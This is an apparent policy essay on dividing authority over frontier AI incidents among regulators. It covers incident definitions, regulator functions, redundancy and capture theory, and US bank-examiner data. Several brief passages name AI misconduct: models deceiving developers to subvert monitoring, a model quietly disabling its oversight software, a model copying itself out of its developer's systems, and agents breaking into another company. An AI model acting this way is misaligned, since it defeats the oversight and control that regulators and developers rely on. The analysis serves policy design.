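# Who should regulate frontier AI incidents when authority is divided among agencies

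## What a frontier AI incident is, and what a regulator must be able to do about one

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time. It can write, program and search, and increasingly it can act on other computer systems without a person approving each step. Frontier developers, the organisations that train these models, are mostly private companies, of which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best known. Lawmakers need a more precise test than "most capable", and several have chosen the amount of computation used in training. California's SB 53, a 2025 state law, applies to models that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train, including later fine-tuning; the text is in AGORA's archive of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model qualifies above a lower threshold, 10^25. The European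 Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a voluntary code that shows developers how to comply with the Act. The experts who chaired its drafting had assumed that its strictest duties would fall on 5 to 15 companies, but they warned that the threshold might soon cover hundreds of models.

When a frontier AI model escapes control, reaches people who shouldn't have it or harms someone, several public bodies may have grounds to act, including a ministry, a cybersecurity agency, a banking or medicines regulator, a state government and a prosecutor. Which of them should act depends partly on the kind of event, and published definitions differ on how to classify such events.

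### Incidents and near misses

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm, or in which safeguards fail in a way that makes serious harm more likely. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Near misses matter to a regulator because they are much more common than harmful events and so provide more to learn from. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1% did major harm, and a separate estimate of up to 300 near misses for every harmful event. It is unknown whether AI follows the same ratio. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) observes that mature high-risk industries systematically collect reports of near misses, but that AI has no widely adopted system for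 doing so.

It matters a great deal whether the definition of an incident requires actual harm. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, reserves the term "AI incident" in *Name it to tame it* for events in which an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to actual harm: injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. An event that is only potentially harmful is an "AI hazard". The EU's legal term, "serious incident", also requires actual harm but sets a higher threshold. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* points out that this is odd in a law that otherwise regulates risk, meaning outcomes that may never happen.

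California's "critical safety incident" works differently. It covers four things:

- someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or takes them, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and does harm, where "catastrophic" means more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over a billion dollars of property damage, from a single incident;
- a developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results;
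- a model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, and does so outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

A developer that followed only the OECD's definition of an incident or only California's would miss events that the other covers. If a chatbot gives one user advice that kills him, that is an incident for the OECD, but on its own it would not normally meet any of California's four tests. If a model quietly disables the software its developer uses to watch it, and an engineer notices before anything else happens, that is a hazard for the OECD, but in California it may be a reportable event, with a deadline of 15 days. New York has since copied California's wording, as Sidhu and colleagues record, after an earlier draft that required 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage. A proposed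 US statute, the FRONTIER Act, has its own definition.

### Stolen weights, loss of control, deception and harm in use

Model weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how a model turns an input into an output. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer being able to monitor it or shut it off. Under California's definition, the theft alone does not count as an incident. The duty to report begins only when someone is hurt, by which time it is probably too late to contain the copy. Other laws on data breaches or theft may well apply, but the report would then go to a different agency.

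Loss of control means that a model acts outside the limits its developer or user has set and they cannot promptly bring it back under control, as when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. California's clause on loss of control also applies only if the event causes injury. Deception of the developer is the only kind of event on the list that counts before any harm occurs. This makes sense because a model that hides its behaviour undermines the monitoring on which every other report depends. It is less clear why the theft of a working copy of the model should count only after it causes harm.

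The remaining kind of incident is harm through use in a sector, such as when a bank's lending system wrongs its customers or a hospital's triage tool misses a stroke. These harms look more familiar, but the bank did not build the model. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes a chain that runs from the developer, through one or more deployers who adapt the model to a task, to the professional user and finally to the person who bears the result. Nobody in the chain sees the whole system, because the developer knows how the model can fail but not how it is used, and the user may never hear of those failure modes.

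### Seven things a regulator must be able to do

Responding to any of these events requires seven functions, listed in the order they are needed. The time scales are rough estimates, not legal deadlines.

| Function | Legal power | Staff and access | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receive reports | A duty on developers to report, with a clear trigger | A secure channel, open to the public as well | Hours to days |
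| Triage | Authority to pass reports to other agencies | Engineers who can judge severity from a thin first report | Hours |
| Investigate | Power to compel records and testimony | Specialists with access to the model, its logs and the developer's staff | Weeks to months |
| Order a stop | An emergency order, which halts or restricts a model before a full proceeding | Enough technical knowledge to say which model, and which uses, must stop | Hours |
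| Punish | Penalties that will survive in court | Lawyers, and evidence from the investigation | Months to years |
| Publish lessons | Permission to disclose, within limits for trade secrets and security | Analysts with records of many incidents | Months |
| Change the rules | Power to make rules, or a route to the legislature | People who follow AI research closely | Months to years |

A regulator must be able to obtain reports of incidents, which has proved difficult in other industries. Wei and Heim report that when the US road safety regulator was unclear about which documents on defects carmakers had to hand over, carmakers denied that defects existed or that the problems concerned safety. One of them later recalled cars for the fault at issue. Some US states exempted encrypted data from their rules on reporting breaches, and companies there stayed silent even when thieves had also taken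 the encryption key. States that closed the loophole saw consumer complaints about data breaches fall by 13.1%. A regulator also cannot rely on developers' automated alarms. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

Triage means deciding how serious a report is and who should deal with it. An agency can do this without being an expert in everything if it knows where to send each report. Wei and Heim give the example of the US Coast Guard's National Response Center, which takes calls about spills, railway accidents and suspicious activity at sea, and routes each to the agency concerned. Triage is harder for AI because there is no standard scale of severity.

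An investigation depends on records made before the incident. According to the recitals of the European Commission's code, the relevant information may be scattered or overwritten by the time a developer learns of an incident. An investigation also requires staff. The code's chairs wanted 100 people in the EU's AI safety unit and 200 for the AI Act as a whole, and they complained that nobody there was responsible for scanning the frontier of AI development.

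Of all the regulator's functions, ordering a stop has the largest gap between how soon it must decide and how soon it will know the facts. The EU gives the Commission this power. Its enforcement powers from 2 August 2026 include demands for information, access to models, and recalls, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). But first reports are meant to be incomplete. Developers that have signed the EU code must report within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, then update every four weeks and send a final report within 60 days of resolving the matter, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). An official who waits until the cause is established will act months late. To act sooner, she needs engineers at hand whose judgement she trusts and a legal standard that allows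 for honest mistakes.

Punishment can make it harder to learn from incidents, because people report freely when a report cannot hurt them. Wei and Heim found that few systems pursue both punishment and learning at once. American aviation separates them. Pilots and others report hazards to NASA, which does not regulate airlines. NASA removes the names, and with some exceptions the aviation regulator cannot use the reports for enforcement. The system has received over two million reports since 1975. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, finds causes and makes recommendations but has no regulatory authority. Aviation's experience is the best argument for deliberately dividing some of the seven functions. But when the US railway regulator copied the NASA scheme, only 23 of 800 railway companies joined, and AI developers, who compete hard and guard their technical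 details, may behave more like railways than airlines.

### Four ways to divide authority

Governments divide authority over AI in four ways, often several at once. Under a division by sector, each sector regulator oversees the AI used in its own industry. A generalist regulator, by contrast, is a single body responsible for AI, or for frontier AI, in every industry. A division by function gives different bodies different steps of the same case. In California, the Office of Emergency Services receives and reviews reports and will publish an anonymised summary each year from 2027. The Department of Technology recommends changes to the law's definitions, which only the legislature can enact. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* notes that the attorney general is responsible for civil penalties.

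Authority divided by ministry is split among government departments. In the US, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates models and writes voluntary standards, is part of the Department of Commerce, while the federal cybersecurity agency is part of the Department of Homeland Security. The theft of a model's weights plausibly falls to both agencies.

Authority is also divided between national and state or regional governments. An unusual provision in SB 53 lets California's emergency office designate a federal rule at least as strict as the state's. A developer may then comply with the federal rule instead, but breaching it still counts as a breach of California law. Under the EU AI Act, reports about high-risk systems go to the market surveillance authority of the country where the incident occurred. Serious incidents with the most capable general-purpose models are reported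 to the AI Office, part of the Commission, under a separate duty. The European Commission's draft guidance on the high-risk rules, *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025), does not cover that duty.

Any of these divisions can produce an overlap, where two or more bodies have authority over the same matter. Chatzitheodorou's *Four clocks, one incident* gives a current example. Since 11 September 2026, a single incident, such as one in software sold around a medical device, may start four separate EU notification deadlines. She worries less about the paperwork than about the first filing, which may become the official record with which every later authority compares the company's account.

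The opposite failure is a gap, where no body has authority or each leaves action to another. Britain's financial regulator identified one in its Mills Review of 2026, which Reed and colleagues discuss. When a firm hands decisions to an autonomous AI agent and the result is bad, the regulator may be unable to identify anyone who was responsible in practice. The knowledge and control may lie with a developer that the regulator does not supervise.

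Overlapping rules are visible, and companies complain about them, but gaps tend to stay hidden until an incident occurs that no agency has authority to handle. Counting duplicated rules will therefore make divided authority look like a problem of cost more than of safety.

### One fault, many industries

Sector regulation assumes that a fault stays mostly within its industry, but a fault in a general-purpose model can spread across industries. Suppose a developer issues an update that makes its model slightly too likely to follow instructions hidden in documents. Within a day, a bank's payment software, a hospital's record system and a utility's maintenance planner all have the same weakness. Three regulators may each see a puzzling local failure and tell their own firm to fix a problem that only the developer can fix. The EU AI Act's definition of systemic risk, which *Obligations of Providers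 of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk* reproduces, includes the risk's ability to spread "at scale across the value chain".

This does not mean one regulator should do everything. A generalist would see the shared fault sooner, but would know less than a bank supervisor about which payment errors matter. Divided systems can work when agencies share information. American pesticide reporting, in Wei and Heim's account, involves farm workers, poison control centres, doctors, most state governments and several federal agencies, with reports passing up from local to national level. In US cybersecurity reporting, by contrast, 22 federal agencies run at least 45 requirements, some duplicating others, and nobody can easily combine the results. The two systems differ in whether a report made to one agency reaches the others in a form they can use.

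Three questions remain open. How should a government allocate the seven functions, and which body should be the lead agency, coordinating the others and answering for the result? Does fragmentation, the division of one regulatory task among several bodies, weaken a generalist regulator by taking away staff, information and authority, or does it provide knowledge and a second check that a single body would lack? And how does regulation change when most developers are private companies, which a government must compel or persuade, rather than state-owned enterprises, which it could in principle instruct?

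## What theory predicts when several agencies share a task

Since the 1960s, political scientists, economists and lawyers have argued about whether a government should ever give one task to two agencies. Most of this work is models and reasoned argument, with little measurement. It can show which conditions make divided authority succeed or fail, but not whether those conditions hold for AI.

Gersen (2013), in *Administrative Law Goes to Wall Street*, considers a legislature that assigns one area of policy to two agencies. It can make their authority exclusive, so that no matter belongs to both, or let them share it, and it can cover the whole area or only part of it. Shared authority creates overlaps and incomplete authority creates gaps, so authority that is both shared and incomplete has both problems. Gersen notes that the edges of the gap will usually be unclear in that case. Authority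 over frontier AI incidents looks most like this last arrangement, with the theft of model weights as an overlap and harm by a bank's autonomous agent as a possible gap.

### Redundancy as insurance

The modern case for overlap goes back to the political scientist Martin Landau. *A Theory of Jurisdictional Assignments in Bureaucracies* (Ting, 2002) summarises his 1969 argument that political leaders can insure themselves against random failures in individual agencies by making the system redundant. Similarly, an airliner has a second engine so that it can keep flying if the first fails.

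Suppose two agencies each catch 70% of AI incidents, and that one agency's misses have nothing to do with the other's. (All the figures in this section's examples are invented.) Each misses 30%, so the share that both miss is 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%. Adding a second agency no better than the first cuts missed incidents by more than two thirds, but this result depends heavily on the assumption that their misses are unrelated.

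But a government that divides a task rarely doubles the budget. Suppose instead that it splits one agency's staff in two, and each half catches only 45% of incidents. Together the halves miss 0.55 × 0.55, or about 30%, the same share the undivided agency missed.

If every engineer has some small, independent chance of spotting any given incident, the chance that all of them miss it is the same whether they work in one agency or two. Halving an agency that catches 70% of incidents would then produce two agencies that catch about 45% each and still about 70% between them. Division helps only if the halves do better than 45%, perhaps because they search in different places. If they do worse, a single agency would have been better.

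There is some reason to expect agencies that share a task to do worse in the case of AI, because each needs its own secure channel for reports, its own access to models and at least a few people who understand what they are looking at. If a country has only forty such people willing to work for the government, spreading them over eight agencies may leave none able to investigate anything. Psychologists have long studied the general problem. In *Redundancy in Task Assignments and Group Performance*, a much older paper republished online in 2025, Zajonc and Smoke (2025) studied how to distribute items of information over a group so that at least one member recalls each of them. Giving everything to everyone presumably overloads people, while giving each item to one person leaves no backup, and they used mathematics to look for the best point between the two.

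Independence is the more doubtful assumption. Suppose that agencies learn of incidents only from developers' reports, and that developers fail to report 20% of them. The agencies together can then catch at most 80%, however many there are. If each agency still catches 70% of all incidents, which is 87.5% of those reported, a second agency raises the total from 70% to about 79%, and a third adds roughly one percentage point. The money would be better spent on getting developers to report more incidents. If they reported 95%, a single agency of the same skill would catch 83%, which exceeds the 80% limit for any number of agencies at the lower reporting rate.

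A second agency adds most when it has its own source of information. A medicines regulator that hears from hospitals, or a bank supervisor that hears from customers, may learn of an incident that the developer never reported or never noticed. A second technical agency that read the same reports and ran the same tests on the same models as the first would add much less, however capable it was. The redundancy argument therefore supports keeping sector regulators involved in detection more than it supports creating a second body of AI specialists.

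### Agencies that respond to each other

In the calculation so far, each agency's skill is fixed. But officials may change how hard they work because they know the other agency exists.

*A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (Ting 2003) models the sharing of a task as a game. A political principal, such as a legislature, chooses how many agencies will handle the task. The agencies then choose their policies or levels of effort, and their goals may be opposed to the principal's. Redundancy can help when no agency shares the principal's goals. It helps less if even one agency has goals close to the principal's, and several agencies may then achieve less than one. They face a collective action problem because each benefits from the others' work and is tempted to leave the task to them.

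Two agencies can miss more incidents than one if each relaxes because it counts on the other. Suppose, using the earlier figures, that two fully staffed agencies could each catch 70% of incidents, but each relaxes until it catches only 40%. Together they miss 36%, while one diligent agency would have missed 30% at half the cost.

Applied to AI, Ting's result implies that if a country already has one committed and competent safety agency, adding a second may do harm by giving the first a reason to put in less effort. A second agency is worth having if the only existing one belongs to a ministry that would rather promote the industry than regulate it. The value of overlap therefore depends on how far the existing agency's goals are from the legislature's, which can't be determined from an organisation chart.

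Ting also finds that redundancy may be unnecessary if the principal can take away an agency's jurisdiction. A single agency that fears losing its task has a reason to perform even without a rival. That threat seems unlikely to work for frontier AI, at least at first, because a legislature can hardly threaten to close the only public body whose staff understand the models unless it can send the work elsewhere.

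*Designing Agencies* (Gersen 2011) restates a more hopeful argument that Gersen first made in the 2000s. Legislatures delegate to agencies because agencies know more, but an agency may neglect to invest in learning. If two agencies share authority, the legislature can reward whichever builds the expertise by giving it more of that authority, or even exclusive control. Gersen also suggests that a legislature might deliberately leave it unclear which agency is in charge, so that each has a reason to learn enough to claim authority. On this view, legislatures should not allocate authority over a new technology according to which agency is the expert today, because the allocation itself affects which agency becomes the expert.

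Gersen's survey also describes how shared authority can protect against capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. A company that wants to influence policy has to win over several agencies instead of one, which costs more. But consumer groups and other outsiders also face higher costs, because they must watch several agencies too. A frontier developer with a large legal department can probably afford this better than a charity with four staff, so it is unclear which side gains.

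The competition argument assumes that agencies want more jurisdiction, but Gersen acknowledges that the evidence for this is mixed. The US Environmental Protection Agency insisted that it had no authority to regulate greenhouse gases in a case that reached the Supreme Court in 2007. The Food and Drug Administration said for many years that it could not regulate tobacco, but later reversed its position. Ting notes that the FBI resisted taking part in narcotics investigations, although the work was close to what it already did and would have increased its budget. The political scientist James Q. Wilson explained such refusals by the risks of a new task, which may blur an agency's sense of mission, impose extra costs and create more opportunities to fail in public.

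Those risks are high for frontier AI. An agency that claims responsibility for runaway models has to master a highly technical subject and deal with powerful companies, and it stands a fair chance of being blamed for a disaster. If agencies avoid this work as the FBI avoided narcotics, leaving authority unclear would mean that no agency takes the job, whereas Gersen hoped that agencies would compete for it.

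### Problems that no regulator owns

The legal scholar Buzbee explained in 2003 why such gaps persist even when everyone can see the problem. He calls this a "regulatory commons", after the tragedy of the commons, in which herders who share a pasture each have too little reason to protect it. When several regulators could act on a problem, each likewise has too little reason to do so.

In theory, doing nothing is the safer course for each agency when a harm's causes and effects do not match any one regulator's jurisdiction and no regulator has primacy over it. People who want action are unsure which agency to contact, so their complaints are spread among several and each agency sees little demand. An agency that does nothing is unlikely to be blamed, since others could have acted as well. An agency that does act cannot control the others, and their decisions may make its own rule ineffective.

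Buzbee expects inaction to be broken by occasional and sometimes strict regulation, often after events have convinced the public that there is a crisis. Foster and Swiney (2021), in *A Biotechnology "Regulatory Commons" Problem*, apply the idea to a dispute in which three Hawaiian counties adopted their own ordinances. They trace the difficulty to fragmented federal, state and local law, in which jurisdictions overlapped and did not match the problem.

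Gersen and Buzbee start from nearly the same facts, several agencies with unclear authority, and reach opposite conclusions because they differ over what an agency stands to gain by moving first. Agencies can be expected to compete if the legislature notices and rewards initiative, and to wait if nobody notices inaction and a failed attempt would hurt them. Both could be right about different parts of AI regulation. After a widely reported break-in by a model, several authorities may want the case, because a penalty or a public hearing brings credit. Few will compete to collect thousands of dull reports of near misses, although those reports could prevent the next break-in. Predictions should therefore be made separately for each task, not for AI incident regulation as a whole.

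Preparing to respond to incidents is another job that brings little credit. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) argues that developers' safety policies concentrate on prevention, under which developers test a model's capabilities and withhold it if safeguards are inadequate. The policies are much weaker on how developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and governments would act together if prevention failed, a weakness he calls the coordination gap. One of his examples is a model that copies itself out of its developer's systems but then fails to improve itself. This is neither safe containment nor the catastrophe the policies were written to address, and he finds that they lack explicit triggers and response plans for it.

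Mengesha explains the gap as a public-goods problem. If one company pays for standby staff, practises for emergencies and commits in advance to slowing down, everyone is safer but only that company bears the cost. Companies also have reasons to keep their plans vague, since precise triggers would leave them less room to bargain with regulators and competitors, and a badly chosen trigger could cause expensive false alarms. Uncertainty makes the problem worse, and Mengesha cites experiments based on climate policy in which players contribute to a common fund to avoid a disaster. When players did not know exactly where the disaster threshold lay, cooperation collapsed, even among those who understood the stakes and preferred to cooperate.

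This is a good account of why companies would underinvest, but it does not establish that governments will too, since taxpayers fund many public goods, including fire brigades. Dividing responsibility can still recreate the problem inside government. If five agencies would all benefit from a joint exercise but the organiser must pay for it from its own budget, each has a reason to wait for another to offer. A lead agency with a budget for exercises would remove that obstacle, though it would not make developers disclose their plans.

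### Two kinds of error in a stop order

A second agency is useful for detection if it catches more incidents. But a regulator deciding whether to issue an emergency order can make two kinds of error. It may leave a dangerous model running, or it may stop a safe one that hospitals and businesses depend on. Larry Heimann, whom Ting lists among those who formalised Landau's idea, made the distinction between these kinds of error central to his 1993 work on the Challenger disaster. A launch can go ahead when it should not, or be delayed when it would have been safe. An organisation that adds checks against one error tends to commit more of the other.

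Suppose two independent agencies would each stop 70% of dangerous models and 5% of safe ones. The law can let either agency act alone or require both to agree. The last two columns of the table assume 1,000 alarms, of which 10 are real.

| Rule | Dangerous models stopped | Safe models stopped | Real dangers stopped, of 10 | False stops, of 990 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agency decides | 70% | 5% | 7 | about 50 |
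| Either may act | 91% | 9.75% | 9.1 | about 97 |
| Both must agree | 49% | 0.25% | 4.9 | about 2 |

Moving from one agency to "either may act" stops 2.1 more real dangers but causes 47 more false stops, or about 22 for each extra danger stopped. The change is worthwhile if leaving a dangerous model running does more than 22 times the harm of stopping a safe one by mistake. If it does less, the government should require both agencies to agree. The same threshold applies to both changes because a single agency's count of each kind of error is exactly halfway between the counts under the two-agency rules. If adding a second agency of equal skill cost nothing, letting one agency decide alone would never be clearly the best rule.

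The answer also depends heavily on how often alarms are real. If one alarm in ten were real, the threshold would fall from about 22 to about 2. A regulator with good triage can therefore use a rule that triggers action more readily than a regulator that receives mostly false alarms could.

The result changes considerably when the agencies are unequally skilled. If the second agency were a weaker one that stops 40% of dangerous models and 15% of safe ones, the pair would stop 82% of dangerous models and about 19% of safe ones under "either may act". Compared with leaving the decision to the stronger agency, the pair would wrongly stop about 118 more safe models for each additional dangerous model it stopped. This is a serious argument against giving every sector regulator the power to shut down a general-purpose model. A sector regulator could still have the power to stop its own banks or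 hospitals from using the model, since it knows the consequences there and a mistake does less damage.

If both agencies rely on the same briefing from the developer, their judgments are not independent, and they will tend to make the same mistakes. Letting either agency act will then catch fewer additional dangers, and requiring both to agree will prevent fewer false stops. Reaching agreement also takes time, which an emergency may not allow.

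American financial law includes both looser and stricter arrangements. Under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, as Gersen describes it, the regulators of securities and of commodity derivatives may each enforce certain rules that the other has written. He observes that this makes enforcement more likely. A new consumer finance bureau could write rules without the approval of other agencies, but a council of financial regulators could set a rule aside by a two-thirds vote, only on the ground that it endangered the banking or financial system. While the council considered a challenge, its chair could suspend the rule for up to 90 days.

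An emergency order on AI could use a similar sequence, with one agency acting at once and others able to overturn the order later by a large majority and on narrow grounds. This would keep the speed of a single decision-maker and add a check on mistaken stops. It would do less to prevent a failure to act, because the other agencies could only review orders the first agency had issued. At least one other agency would also need the power to start the process.

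### The case for a specialised agency

The simplest argument for a dedicated AI regulator is technical. A task should go to the organisation that already does something similar, or to a new one if none does. Frontier models are new, few people understand them, and a fault in one model can appear in many industries at once. Putting those experts in one agency would let them learn from every case, whereas a bank supervisor might see only one serious AI failure in several years.

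Ting is sceptical of technical explanations for how government divides tasks among agencies. Congress set up 246 agencies between 1924 and 1973, but during those years it also gave many new tasks to existing ones. It is hard to judge in advance which tasks are similar. In the 1930s, for example, it was not obvious whether the food and drug regulator or the trade regulator should oversee food and drug advertising. Agencies with several tasks have also had mixed results. The Social Security Administration handled disability insurance badly when it took on that program, while the Forest Service managed a wide range of dissimilar tasks very successfully.

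These replies weaken the claim that new technology always requires a new agency. They are less effective against the narrower claim about frontier AI, which rests on scarce staff and shared faults. Both are specific reasons why experience with one model would help with the next, whatever industry uses it. The objection about similarity is strongest for harms that arise in use. A model that gives bad medical advice is partly an AI problem and partly a medical one, and an AI agency has no special claim to the medical part.

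Ting's own model instead addresses whether one agency should do both of two tasks. Each task succeeds or fails, and an agency can raise the chance of success, φ, only by spending more. The cost is proportional to φ², so each further increase costs more than the last. The legislature sees whether a task succeeded but not how hard the agency tried, and the agency can keep unspent money as slack. Before the work begins, the legislature sets a budget and promises a reward for good outcomes.

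When one agency handles two tasks, the legislature can reserve a large reward for success in both. Effort on one task then becomes more valuable to the agency as the other becomes more likely to succeed, so the agency has a reason to work on both. With two agencies, the legislature can reward each only for its own results. Combining the tasks therefore gives the legislature more influence over an agency that wants to do less than the legislature would like. But an agency that cares more about one of the tasks than the legislature does may move money towards that task. Separate agencies with separate budgets prevent this.

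Suppose a government asks one agency both to promote the use of AI and to stop dangerous AI models. If officials enjoy promotion more than policing, Ting's model implies that separate agencies should do the two jobs. One agency could still handle two safety tasks that officials merely find tedious, such as inspecting developers and checking their reports. Ting deliberately leaves out any practical benefit of combining tasks so that he can study incentives alone. Since shared expertise is the main technical reason for a specialised AI agency, his result can't by itself settle whether to divide the work.

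The legal scholar Eric Biber has also written about how agencies with several goals tend to neglect those that are hard to measure, a common reason for splitting agencies. *Clarity or collaboration* (2017), a formal model in the *Journal of Theoretical Politics*, questions that remedy. It confirms that conflicting missions harm an agency's performance, but the tasks behind those missions may need close coordination. In the model, the need for coordination grows when confusion about priorities does the most damage, so the cases where reformers most want to split an agency can also be those where splitting it does the most harm.

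The argument applies to AI evaluation. An agency that helps companies test their models may learn about a weakness months before an enforcement agency does. Separating the two agencies avoids a conflict between helping companies and punishing them, but it also means that the agency that learns of the weakness first cannot issue orders. Somebody then has to decide what the testing agency must tell the enforcement agency, and how quickly.

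The remaining objection to a specialised agency is the risk of regulatory capture. An agency that regulates only frontier developers will deal with the same few companies every day, recruit from them and lose staff to them. A general consumer or competition authority also oversees other industries, so it depends less on any one of them, but it will know less about AI. On the theory alone, an agency cannot have the specialist's knowledge without some of the specialist's dependence on the industry.

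### Overlap, centralisation and coordination

In their 2019 book on the reorganisation of government, the American law professors Alejandro Camacho and Robert Glicksman distinguish how far agencies' authority overlaps, how centralised it is and how closely the agencies coordinate. Two agencies may coordinate closely or not at all, whether or not their jurisdictions overlap. Debates about AI regulation often present a choice between a single agency and better coordination among the existing ones, but in this framework the first is a question of centralisation and the second a question of coordination.

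Camacho and Glicksman (2019) show in *Differentiating Coordination and Overlap in Banking Regulation* why the distinction between coordination and overlap matters. Some financial institutions could effectively choose which regulator supervised their soundness, and could pick the weakest. Congress responded to the financial crisis with more coordination among regulators, none of whom could command the others. The chapter argues that Congress overlooked the option of creating more overlap, which might have worked better because institutions could not then have escaped a strong regulator by choosing a weak one. AI developers might also be able to choose their regulator if the supervisor depended on whether they described a model as a medical device, a security tool or a general assistant.

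The choices can also differ by function. *The Functions of Overlapping Pollution Control Federalism*, a chapter by the same pair, criticises earlier scholars for debating overlap between federal and state authorities without asking which function they meant. Two governments might usefully monitor the same river while only one sets the legal limit on pollution. For AI incidents, the calculations above suggest overlap in detection, provided the agencies have different sources. They give much weaker support for letting many agencies stop a general-purpose model. A central inbox for reports makes sense if every agency with a legitimate need can read them.

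Agencies with overlapping authority can come into conflict. The Federalist Society's *"Agency vs. Agency," and Other Problems of Overlapping Jurisdiction* describes how two US regulators, one responsible for energy and the other for commodity derivatives, litigated against each other in federal court over which had jurisdiction. Agencies may also read the same statute differently. Gersen argues that this is not always a defect, because the same word may sensibly mean different things in different fields. But differing readings could still be a problem for a developer that has fifteen days to decide whether an event counts as an incident.

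Jody Freeman and Jim Rossi, in a 2012 article on what they call shared regulatory space, looked for ways to manage such overlap without abolishing it. A reviewer in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, credits them with moving beyond administrative law's usual focus on single agencies. The tools they examined include duties to consult, written agreements between agencies, joint rules and direction from the president. These vary a good deal in strength. An agency can satisfy a duty to consult by holding a meeting that has no effect on its decision. A written agreement can settle in advance who contacts whom during an incident, but an agency that breaks it may face no consequences. Presidential direction can resolve a dispute quickly, but it also exposes a safety decision to politics.

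Mengesha proposes a "Scenario Response Registry" for emergencies. A public authority would maintain a set of scenarios, and developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file plans for responding to them. The registry's staff would compare the plans and look for steps that two organisations each expected the other to take. Developers with good plans might receive lighter regulation or access to public computing resources. Companies could also post bonds, which they would lose if they failed to act when a trigger they had declared themselves was met.

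The proposal addresses the gaps that Buzbee described by requiring each organisation to say in advance what it will leave to others. Mengesha acknowledges that it could fail in several ways. Organisations may file impressive plans that they have neither the staff nor the intention to carry out. The scenarios may omit the event that actually happens, and companies or agencies may try to influence which scenarios the panel chooses. Regular exercises would expose some of these problems. For example, if a plan names a duty officer, it is easy to check by telephoning her.

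Advocates of coordination seldom mention that it can lead agencies to make the same mistakes. In the first example, two agencies miss only 9% of incidents because their errors are independent. If they merge their analysis teams, agree on one interpretation of every report and defer to a common adviser, they will lose most of the benefit of having two agencies. They should share reports and evidence quickly, but where the law relies on the second agency as a check, each should reach its own judgement before learning the other's conclusion.

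## Measured effects of divided oversight on cost, enforcement and staffing

The effects of divided oversight are hard to measure because companies often have some say in who regulates them. If banks under one agency fail more often than banks under another, the first agency may be lax, or weak banks may have sought it out. The best evidence comes from American banking, where a rule assigns examiners to many banks on a fixed schedule. None of this evidence concerns AI, and examiners of AI models lack the accounting rules and long record of failures that bank examiners work from.

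### Two examiners for the same bank

A US bank gets its charter, or licence to operate, from either the federal government or a state. The state's banking department and a federal agency both supervise banks with state charters. The federal agency is the Federal Reserve if the bank is a member of the Federal Reserve System, and otherwise the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits. The Riegle Act of 1994 encouraged state and federal examiners to take turns, so that a bank would not face both in the same year.

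*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) used these turns as a natural experiment, with data on examinations from 1996 to 2010. A turn lasts 12 months, or 18 for smaller banks, and the bank cannot choose whose turn it is. Each examination ends with a rating from 1 (little or no concern) to 5 (extreme concern). A worse rating can raise the bank's deposit insurance premiums or stop it from merging with another bank. Since both examiners see the same bank and apply the same rules, a consistent difference between their ratings should come from the examiners.

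The table shows the percentage of rating changes that came from federal examiners. If both sides applied the rules identically, every figure would be close to 50%.

| Banks | Federal share of downgrades | Federal share of upgrades |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve members | 73% | 35% |
| Non-members, under the FDIC | 60% | 46% |
| All | 62% | 45% |

Agarwal and colleagues report that federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners, although the pooled figures give a ratio of about 1.6 to 1. Federal examiners made a larger share, 69%, of the more serious downgrades, those to a rating of 3 or worse. The gap was widest in the management part of the rating, which depends most on the examiner's judgement. Assessing a frontier model is at present almost entirely a matter of judgement, so two AI agencies with the same rulebook might differ even more.

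State examiners also partly reversed federal examiners' downgrades. The average bank was about 7% more likely to be downgraded than upgraded at a first federal examination, and about 5% more likely to be upgraded than downgraded at the state examination that followed. Under federal supervision, banks held more capital, reported more bad loans and earned lower returns, while their lending grew at the same rate. These changes were small, at 3% to 5% of a bank's usual variation for each extra quarter of federal oversight. Some banks began to adjust their accounts in the two quarters before federal examiners arrived, and an AI developer that knew the date of an evaluation could presumably prepare similarly.

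The start of the rotation allows a separate comparison, because many of these banks had previously faced both examiners in every period. Agarwal and colleagues matched them with similar national banks and savings banks, whose oversight had not changed, and followed both groups for two years before and after. After rotation began, the state-chartered banks received better ratings and reported fewer bad loans. They also spent less relative to their income, so the reform saved them money. The researchers conclude that supervision became more lenient. They assume that the stricter examiner had the last word when both examined a bank, which seems reasonable, since the bank had to satisfy both.

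Agencies that take turns provide much less redundancy than agencies that work side by side, because only one examines at a time. On an 18-month cycle, the stricter examiner returns after three years, when a frontier model would probably be obsolete. A government that wants a second check on frontier developers should have both agencies examine the same model, even though this costs more.

### Whether leniency did harm

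Washington Mutual, a savings bank with $300 billion in assets, failed in 2008 after its two federal supervisors disagreed and corrective action came late. Congressional investigators blamed the failure, the largest of any bank in US history, mostly on inconsistent oversight. This is only one case, and neither supervisor was a state agency, so Agarwal and colleagues looked for a similar pattern nationwide.

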